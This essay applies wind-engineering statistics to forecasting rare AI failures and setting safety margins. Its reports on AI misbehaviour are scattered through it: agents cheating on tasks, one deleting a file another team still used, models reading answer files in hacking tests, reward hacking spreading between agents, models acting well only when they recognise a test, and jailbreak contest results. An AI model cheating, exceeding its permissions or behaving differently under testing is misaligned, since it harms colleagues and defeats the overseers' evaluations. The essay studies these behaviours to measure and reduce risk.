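Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI shortened its estimate of how long AI models' time horizons for hacking tasks take to double. In November 2025, AISI estimated 8 months, which would mean 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Newer models then exceeded the projections.

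Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March this already felt "much too conservative", because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so the January guess may have been fairly good.

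The growth rate of time horizons is easier to estimate than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% error in the growth rate would turn tenfold growth over a year into eightfold or thirteenfold.

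A trend in test results may also differ from the trend in actual use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimate of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time was 33 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure for Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

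These trends all describe capability. A trend in severe failures would be much harder to fit, because each version produces few or none before its replacement arrives.

### Pooling records across models

Combining the records of several AI models would give more data, as it does for neighbouring wind stations, but the models may differ far more than the stations do.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The highest rate in the table comes from Faisal, and the other results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

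| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, while individual wind stations differed from the smoothed US map by up to about 20%. The average of the first and last rows is 32%, which describes neither model. Pooling by developer might be reasonable for the two OpenAI models, but the three Google models' rates differ by a factor of eight.

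Despite these differences, AI models could in principle share only a tail shape parameter, as the stations behind the US wind maps do, even if some models fail far more often than others. Schwarzer and Niekum's training changed this shape, which is a reason for doubt, but they also note that safety training leaves the shape unchanged if it lowers every risk score by the same factor. Successive versions of one model might therefore be similar enough to pool, but a developer would have to check this for each new version.

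A model's record in one use may not apply to another use either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Overall, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It rose for four models, but each model had only 23 runs per set of instructions, so a small rise could be chance. The models and exercises were the same throughout, so a few sentences of instructions accounted for the fall in the overall rate.

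### New tasks and adaptive attackers

Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, but new tasks or adaptive attackers can make them unrepresentative.

When users give agents longer tasks, each query covers more actions and so more chances to fail. Suppose that each action an agent takes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious failure. A task with ten actions then fails about once in 10,000 times, and a task with 1,000 actions about once in 100 times. If users move from the short task to the long one, the return period in queries becomes 100 times shorter, although the agent is no less reliable per action. Counting exposure in actions or agent-hours corrects for this, but not for the greater access that people tend to give an agent along with a longer task.

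Attackers are a harder problem because, unlike wind, they search for weaknesses. Suppose a particular query reliably draws a harmful answer, and a service that receives a billion queries a day gets that one by chance about once a day. If someone notices and posts it online, and 1,000 people send it the next day, the failure's return period falls from a billion queries to a million, even though the model hasn't changed.

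Success is uneven in Gray Swan's public contests, where people try to make AI models break their rules. In November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Many participants probably sent only a few messages, but skill must also have varied. Those who succeeded did so 133 times on average, which suggests that people reused what worked.

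Such contests record how people adapt to a model, and the number of attempts measures exposure. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. A developer could use this record to estimate what a larger group of similar attackers would achieve, as long as those attackers used the methods known that month.

As a more general solution, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability in actual use and updating the forecast. New tasks and attacks then enter the record as they appear. Forecasting next month from last month's use also reduces the extrapolation ratio to about 1, from millions in the earlier chatbot example.

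But monitoring can't help with the first month. It also takes a lot of compute, because measuring an elicitation probability can require hundreds of answers to each query. A developer who measures only one query in 1,000 is back to a ratio of 1,000.

Monthly forecast updates could cope with gradual change. If failures became more frequent as fast as METR's time horizon has grown, which nobody has shown, the rate would rise by about 21% in a month and tenfold in a year. The method's forecasts are often off by far more than 21%, so a month's change would hardly matter. But monthly updates would be too slow for an attack that spreads online in a day, and they would help with a catastrophic failure only if less serious signs appeared first.

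### When a model recognises a test

An evaluation can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Some test failures have no counterpart in ordinary work. In Kouremetis's exercises, models searched the internet for published solutions and read files containing the answers in the test infrastructure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also looking for the answers to a test. A customer's project usually has no answer file, so counting such failures could overstate how badly an agent would behave in use, unless it takes similar shortcuts there.

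The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of test queries. Models may have cheated less after Kouremetis's warning because they expected a check, but the same instructions also stated the rules more clearly, which could also explain the drop.

A test with no failures can be much less informative if the model recognises even some of the test queries. Suppose it recognises 99% of them and never fails on those. In a test of 100,000 queries, only 1,000 then show how the model behaves in use. If none of them produces a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate in use at 1 in 333 instead of 1 in 33,000. The Gumbel-tail method would also be wrong by a factor of 100 if the recognised queries all had very low risk scores, so its forecast for a billion queries would apply to only 10 million.

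The analyst doesn't know what share of test queries the model recognises as tests, and can't find out by adding more queries of the same kind. Data from monitored use avoid most of this problem because the queries are real. Before release, a developer can make tests resemble real use as closely as possible, but trusting a result with no failures still depends on an assumption about how many of the queries the model recognised as tests.

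### Failures with a common cause

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a query that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Failures may therefore come in clusters, like gusts in a storm. Statisticians measure this with the extremal index θ, the reciprocal of the average cluster size. It is 1 if failures occur singly and 0.01 if they come in clusters of 100. For n dependent observations and a high level x, the chance that none exceeds x is approximately

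F(x)^(θn)

where F(x) is the chance that a single observation stays at or below x. As far as the maximum is concerned, n clustered observations are worth only θn independent ones.

Two hypothetical services each average 100 failures a year. In the first, failures arrive singly and at random. In the second, they cluster in bursts of 100, with one burst a year on average.

| | Single failures | Bursts of 100 |
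|---|---|---|
| Extremal index | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average failures per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a month without failures | 0.02% | 92% |
| Chance of a year without failures | practically 0 | 37% |
| Chance of at least 200 failures in a year | practically 0 | 26% |

A one-month trial would almost certainly reveal the problem in the first service but usually miss it in the second. After a month without failures, an analyst who assumed that failures were independent would put the rate below 36 a year, although the true average is 100. If the analyst applied the same rule to bursts, the upper limit would be 36 bursts a year, or 3,600 failures. If the trial did include a burst, its 100 failures would provide no more information about how often bursts occur than a single failure.

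Clustering matters more for AI failures than for wind damage to buildings. Once a gust has torn off a roof, later gusts in the same storm may add little damage. But a cluster of 100 harmful answers can harm 100 people, so the size of clusters matters as well as their frequency.

AI agents that work together can also copy each other's failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. The behaviour also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32%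 of those that had seen an empty record.

In a simple model of contagion, each cheating agent leads R others to cheat on average. If R is below 1, the average cluster size is 1/(1 − R), so the extremal index is 1 − R. The average cluster has two agents when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, a cluster can keep growing until few agents are left to join it. A test with 256 agents can't contain a cluster of 10,000, so clusters in a small test may be far smaller than those in a large deployment.

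If the process is otherwise stable, dependence between failures is easier to deal with than a change in the model or its users. An analyst can treat each cluster of related failures as one event, as wind engineers do with storms, and record its size. But separating clusters by a time gap may not work for AI, because a flaw stays in every copy until the developer fixes it, so failures months apart can have the same cause. Investigators would have to group failures by cause, which takes more work and leaves a much smaller sample. If each successful participant in Gray Swan's November contest counts as one cluster, the 157,308 successes become 1,179 clusters. The count would be lower if participants learned from each other, or higher if some found several unrelated weaknesses.

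## Can rare failures be provoked or calculated instead of extrapolated?

Where station records contain too few hurricanes, wind engineers simulate storms instead of extrapolating from the data. AI developers have an advantage over wind engineers because they can work with the system itself. They can alter a copy so that it fails often, study the numbers inside it, or break a possible catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. None of these methods requires fitting a line to the highest evaluation scores, but each depends on its own assumptions.

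### Provoking failures in an altered copy

Importance sampling draws from an altered source in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it is harmful. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, and sample k answers from the copy. If P(x) is the probability that the original model writes the answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the copy does, the estimate is

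p ≈ (1/k) × [sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful answers]

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of an answer. Both probabilities are easy to calculate from the answer's tokens.

Suppose the copy gives 500 answers and 50 of them, or 10%, are harmful. The copy was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write 40 of these, so each has a weight of 0.001. It was 500 times more likely to write the other ten, so each has a weight of 0.002. The weights add up to 0.06, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate for the original of 0.00012, or about 1 harmful answer in 8,300. If the developer had asked the original model 500 times, they would have had a 94% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

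This calculation doesn't assume a particular shape for the tail. Over many repetitions, its estimates average out to the true rate, as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the copy rarely produces one of the original's failures.

Suppose the original also fails in a second way, once in 1,000 answers, and the alteration doesn't make this failure more common. The true rate is then 0.00112. There is a 61% chance that 500 answers from the copy don't include the second failure, just as a wind record may not include a hurricane. The estimate then stays near 0.00012, more than nine times too low. The developer would have no warning, because the 50 weights are all similar and the usual standard error would be only about 14% of the estimate. If the second failure appears once, its weight is 1, and the estimate jumps to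 0.0021, nearly twice the true rate. If the copy can't produce that failure at all, the estimate will be too low however many answers the developer samples.

### What the estimates and repeated queries showed

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, using the 313 harmful requests. They compared its estimates with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 answers from the original model. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than simply repeating the request to reach similar accuracy, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

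The comparison provides little evidence about even rarer failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average, so the sample is a very rough benchmark. The group also left out requests that produced no failures in 10,000 answers, and the true rate is probably lowest for those requests.

The 10,000 repetitions are informative in their own right. The other four models also looked much less safe after repetition, as Llama-3.1-8B did.

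| Model | Harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

None of these requests used a trick to bypass the model's refusals. A service with a billion queries a day could easily receive some common requests 10,000 times, so many of these failures would occur in ordinary use.

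The group also tested two models on harmless questions that might lead them to flatter the user or invent facts, with 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain repetition at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Small changes in wording often shifted the estimated probabilities by several orders of magnitude, even though another model had rephrased the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, which is far too low for the group to check by repetition. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request in other words.

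These estimates were also the basis of the group's forecasts for unseen paraphrases. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries whose probability is at most τ, the chance that the riskiest of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of evaluation queries have a p above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. But if no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Importance sampling can find rare answers to a known query, but we still need a model of the tail or a much larger evaluation to find out how dangerous the rarest queries are. Importance sampling could also supply more realistic risk scores for the Gumbel-tail method.

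The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. It relies on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the original model's harmless answers, the estimated rate would average at least 1 in 1,000, even if the original model never gave a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first. They explain how to extend it to longer conversations, where the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If each turn's weight can range from a half to two, the weight of a 20-turn conversation can range from about one millionth to about one million. A few conversations with very large weights could then dominate the estimate, which would make the method hard to use for agents that take many steps.

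### Estimating failures from inside the model

Importance sampling works only if it finds some failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that it may find no catastrophic ones, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Developers usually look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then train the model until those inputs no longer cause it. But users may try something the developers never considered, attackers may search harder, and a capable model may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

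*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 256-digit binary number that looks random. Finding a text that produces one chosen number isn't feasible, but estimating the chance that a random text will produce it is easy. If the outputs are as good as random, that chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

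The Alignment Research Center hopes to do something similar for AI models. Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action only when 20 internal features are all unusually strong, and each is that strong for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are strong at once is 1 in 10⁴⁰. A developer could calculate this probability without seeing the catastrophic action happen.

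This calculation assumes that the features are independent instead of assuming a tail family, and that assumption can be just as wrong. If one input in a million makes all 20 features strong at once, the true probability is at least one in a million, which is 34 orders of magnitude higher than the calculated one. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs.

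Wu and Hilton compared four methods for estimating the probability of a rare event, using language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The event was that a particular token, such as an odd word in Spanish text, would be the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs.

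Two of the methods used importance sampling, with altered inputs instead of an altered model. The other two looked at the model's internal numbers:

- One split the model's internal state, just before it chose a token, into two parts. It then paired every first part in the sample with every second part, as if they were independent. From n runs this makes n² artificial states, so 65,000 runs can stand in for about 4 billion.
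- The other fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, and extended it to zero. This is an extrapolation with an assumed tail.

Importance sampling did best and the recombined states came second. The normal distribution was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

In these tests, the methods often gave an estimate of exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This made the tests easier than real use, where a developer wouldn't know those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison in 2026 without the adjustment, using a scoring rule that can handle zeros. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining internal states avoided this but overestimated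 the probabilities, particularly for the rarest tokens.

The same paper introduced a method based on splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. If one internal state in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for eight levels, the final event has a probability of 1 in 100 million. At each level, the method discards the states that fall short, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly to look for states that get further.

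The new method, splitting, gave estimates that were less biased but more scattered than those from recombined states. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Wind engineers similarly err on the safe side when they prefer the Gumbel tail to a bounded one.

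Splitting also brings back the problem of choosing a tail. To vary the copies realistically, it needs a distribution of internal states, and the researchers chose one with heavier tails than a normal distribution. They traced some of the worst underestimates to a mismatch between the assumed tail and the real one.

### Calculating without running the model

*Competing with sampling* describes the narrower goal that researchers at the Alignment Research Center adopted in 2025, which is to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can. They suspect that this is always possible. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on this work, they conjecture that a method using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as sampling can.

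They have since done this for one kind of simple network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the numbers in each layer by their averages, their spread, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. They then calculate how this description changes from layer to layer until they reach the output, without running any inputs through the network.

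In one test, they estimated the chance that an output would exceed a high threshold. The typical error was under 30% for probabilities near 1 in 570,000, using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. Sampling with the same budget would find no examples 99% of the time. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too small for sampling to detect.

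However, these networks had random weights, as networks do before training. The method approximates the numbers inside a network with a bell curve, and training can create unusual patterns that the curve leaves out. Even on random networks, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling when the network had eight hidden layers. The inputs also came from a known mathematical distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for what users will type.

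The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. The center has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates, but the contest too is for random networks.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems is to run it and count. He puts the chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks failure may become clear within 6 to 12 months.

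Calculating the probability of a catastrophic failure also requires a precise test for whether an action is catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build one that detects catastrophes without also ruling out useful models. Even a perfect calculation would leave out any kind of harm that the test doesn't detect.

### Multiplying through a chain of steps

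To estimate the risk of an accident that no plant has had, nuclear engineers break it into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches according to whether each safety system works.

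Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps then fail 1 time in 100, and the containment building leaks in 1 of 100 such cases. Multiplying these three rates gives one release of radiation in 10 million years. Engineers can test pumps and inspect pipes, so they can estimate each rate from records much shorter than 10 million years.

Calculating the risk requires assuming that the list of steps to failure is complete, just as extrapolating it requires assuming a tail family. If an operator's mistake could also cause a release about once in 100,000 years, the true risk would be roughly 100 times the calculated one. An analyst who never thought of that route would leave it out, and better data on pipes and pumps wouldn't reveal the omission.

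Most analyses of AI catastrophes don't get as far as numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that they usually express uncertainty through discussion or a range of scenarios. One of the most detailed exceptions comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, many of them at the research organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states, with and without help from AI. For each, they calculated

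expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and causing $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of its steps. An attacker might have to get into a network, gain more privileges, move to other machines and then encrypt the files. The group asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and multiplied them. Slightly overestimating every step can therefore make the result far too high. If experts give each of ten steps a 60% chance when the true chance is 50%, they get an overall chance of 0.6% instead of 0.1%, about six times the true figure.

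### How far the experts' estimates spread

No data connects an AI model's test scores with the success of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. For each number, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again.

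For one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve increasingly hard hacking tasks. Their estimates differed far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability, unlike the number of attackers, can't exceed 1.

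The experts' stated ranges did not reliably reflect how much they disagreed. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should probably give a wide range. To check this, the group calculated, for each expert, the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the others as when they agreed. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since all nine experts could be wrong together.

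For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five experts. In the ransomware scenario, where the group could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the expected damage would be too low by a factor of 37. In some cases, the humans' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

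With the AI systems of late 2025, the calculated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will help experts see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when a risk assessment gives only a rating of "moderate" or "high".

Their model also leaves out most of the features that produce extreme events. It treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure, and it excludes entirely new kinds of attack. It estimates average damage, although the group expects the damage per attack to have a heavy tail. They suggest modelling that tail separately, which would again require estimating its shape.

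They also assumed that attackers can always get around an AI model's safeguards. Repeated sampling suggests this is plausible for a weakly protected model, since an attacker can send the same request many times. For models with stronger safeguards, importance sampling could replace this assumption with a measured probability.

Other accidents may not consist of separate steps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered fault trees, event trees and step-by-step probabilities for studying how people might lose control of AI, but chose other methods. One looks for dangers that arise gradually from normal variation in how people work, without any single control failing. For example, staff who review an AI agent's changes might approve them a little faster each month because the agent is usually right, until nobody is really checking. An analyst could describe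 this danger in detail without having any probabilities to multiply.

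## How could a safety margin for an AI system be set on these lines?

Forecast lines, importance sampling and expert estimates are all ways to estimate a risk. They don't determine how much risk is acceptable, or what a developer should do when the estimate is too high. For buildings, a committee settles both questions before design begins, by setting a design wind speed for each grade of building. One could adapt this procedure to AI systems, but someone would have to choose several numbers that nobody has had to choose before.

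### A procedure in five steps

1. Sort the uses of AI by what a failure would do, as risk categories do for buildings. A chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that can change settings on a hospital's network belong in different classes, even if both run on the same model.
2. For each class, set a limit on the risk score or loss, and decide what chance of exceeding it people will tolerate over the whole deployment. The limit corresponds to a building's strength. It's the worst that the filters, human reviewers and other defences around the model can cope with.
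3. Estimate the return level, meaning the score or loss that the deployment will exceed with only the tolerated chance.
4. Add a margin in case the estimate is too low.
5. Compare the result with the limit. If it is too high, cap the number of queries, add safeguards, or delay the release until more training or testing brings it down.

The tolerated chance of exceedance converts into a return period. For an ordinary building, a return period of 14 times the assumed 50-year life keeps that chance near 7%. The same multiple works for any other measure of exposure, so a developer who expects N queries and accepts a 7% chance would estimate the level that one query in 14N exceeds.

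The table suggests who might choose or estimate each number.

| Decision | For buildings | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence classes | The committee that writes the code | A regulator or standards body |
| Limit | The engineer, who provides the strength | The developer and its customer, whose defences have to cope |
| Tolerated chance of exceedance | The committee, guided by existing buildings | A legislature or regulator |
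| Return level | Researchers who map the whole country | An outside evaluator, or the developer using a prescribed method |
| Margin for error | The committee | The standards body, using the record of earlier forecasts |
| Action when the limit is too low | A building official, who can refuse a permit | The developer, or a regulator with the power to stop a release |

The tolerated chance is probably the hardest of these to choose. A higher figure lets the developer release sooner, but most of the harm would fall on other people, so the developer is a poor choice to set it. AI has no accepted practice like the one that guided the US wind targets, so whoever sets the first figure will have to defend it as a value judgement.

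A regulator doesn't have to set every figure. Zhou and Fong note that a building's owner may have a say in the return period for sway. A company that buys an AI service could likewise decide how often it will accept badly formatted invoices.

Someone also has to keep the figures up to date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that progress will depend on institutions that can maintain and update risk models over time. Leading AI models change every few months, so a committee that published a new edition about every six years, as happens with the wind standard, would be setting margins for models no longer in use.

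### A worked example

Take the invented forecast line from the earlier section on small evaluations. An evaluation of 1,000 queries puts the elicitation probability p of the riskiest query at 0.01%, so −log p is 9.21, and each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5. Suppose the limit on p is 1%, for which −log p is 4.61. The number of queries at which the line reaches the limit is

n = 1,000 × 10^[ln(9.21/4.61) / ln 1.5]

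The ratio 9.21/4.61 is 2, and ln 2 / ln 1.5 is 1.71, so n is about 51,000. Without a margin for error, the developer could release the model for that many queries.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in their test on dangerous information, they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. If the safety margin requires the forecast to be below the limit by that factor, it can be at most 0.02%, for which −log p is 8.52. The same formula then allows only about 1,600 queries, 1/33 of the number allowed without the margin.

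These figures are illustrative, since the line is invented and the 1% limit is arbitrary. The margin is also rough, because it comes from Jones and colleagues' average error, which varied a good deal between their tests. The table shows what each version would allow.

| Source of the margin | Margin (orders of magnitude) | Highest forecast allowed | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 1% | 51,000 |
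| Test that counted any answer with the key word | 0.17 | 0.68% | 32,000 |
| Dangerous sentences, evaluations of 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 0.05% | 3,000 |
| Dangerous sentences, all evaluation sizes | 1.7 | 0.02% | 1,600 |

The 0.17 comes from an easier task with larger probabilities. A developer in a hurry would very likely prefer it, so the choice of margin shouldn't be left to the developer.

Some errors are much larger than the average, so the average error is not a confidence bound either. A bound needs a record of earlier forecasts whose true values later became known. Suppose a standards body has 19 such forecasts, for similar models and extrapolation ratios. If the next forecast is of the same kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest shortfall. The next one therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of falling further short than all the others, so the largest shortfall on record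 serves as a margin with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence the body would need 999 forecasts, and a new type of model could make all of them irrelevant.

The example does not yet include a tolerated chance. The line gives the level that one query in 51,000 exceeds, so a deployment of 51,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one query above that level. The next table applies the tolerated chances from the four risk categories for buildings.

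| Tolerated chance of a query with p above 1% | Return period as a multiple of the deployment | Queries allowed without a margin | Queries allowed with a margin of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1 | 51,000 | 1,600 |
| 15% (category I) | 6 | 8,500 | 260 |
| 7% (category II) | 14 | 3,700 | 110 |
| 3% (category III) | 34 | 1,500 | 46 |
| 1.7% (category IV) | 60 | 850 | 26 |

With the margin included, the query limits for the four building categories are all lower than the number of queries the evaluation used. This is arguably too strict. Winds exceed a building's design speed far more often than they bring the building down, and a query with a p of 2% does no harm unless somebody sends it and gets a bad answer.

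The right multiple also depends on which failures the developer is most worried about. The worst p is the right quantity to limit if an attacker can repeat the riskiest query, but the aggregate risk matters more for accidents in ordinary use. On this line, 51,000 queries carry a 6.6% chance of at least one failure, which is already close to the building standard without a further multiple.

### Acting on the result

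A cap makes sense for a pilot with a few hundred customers. It would be useless for a service with a billion queries a day, which receives 51,000 queries in about four seconds. A large service would have to change the model or its safeguards instead, and the line can show how much improvement it needs.

Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful answers to every query. The model's p can then be as high as 10% before the chance of a harmful answer getting past the filter reaches 1%. This raises the number of queries allowed from 51,000 to 2.6 million, or from 1,600 to 9,300 with the margin of 1.7. A filter that stopped 99% of harmful answers to every query would meet the limit for any number of queries, without a forecast, because p cannot exceed 100%.

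That calculation depends on the 99% figure holding for every query. A filter could also reach 99% overall by stopping everything on most queries and nothing on a few. The riskiest query would then be as dangerous as before, and attackers would look for it. The developer would have to run the forecast on the model and filter together, using queries written to get past both.

A delay helps only if something changes in the meantime. For instance, running more evaluation queries can reduce the forecast's error, which averages 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and 1.3 with 1,000. In the example, cutting the margin from 2.0 to 1.3 would triple the allowance, from 1,000 queries to 3,000. Testing can also show that the line is steeper than it looked, which would shrink the allowance.

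### The thresholds that companies use now

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for deciding when a model needs more protection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. In established risk management, by contrast, criteria for acceptable risk are usually based on explicit methods for working out how much risk is tolerable.

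A capability threshold is useful because a developer can test for an ability before release without forecasting the tail of a distribution. But it doesn't account for exposure. The same threshold applies to a pilot with 1,000 users and to a service with a billion queries a day, although the service is far more likely to receive a query that gets past the safeguards.

The thresholds are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for a risk tolerance stated as a numerical severity and probability, and gave OpenAI's framework 0% on this criterion. That framework defines its "High" threshold as capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". One reader may take "significantly" to mean a 10% increase and another a tenfold one.

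Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is how much it changes the risk relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they use different baselines, including human performance. If the baseline moves, risk can increase greatly even though every release passes. For example, if each release may be 10% riskier than the models already available, ten releases in a row can pass while the risk grows 2.6-fold. Wind engineers avoid this problem by judging each building against a fixed probability rather than against other buildings.

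Regulators haven't filled the gap. The EU AI Act's code of practice asks companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to the procedure described here. It urges companies and governments to quantify the likelihood and impact of harms, decide which combinations are intolerable, and design thresholds with "adequate margins of safety" for uncertain estimates. But people could still disagree widely about what is "adequate", since in the worked example reasonable people could choose margins that differ by more than a factor of ten.

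### How far "low risk" rests on judgement

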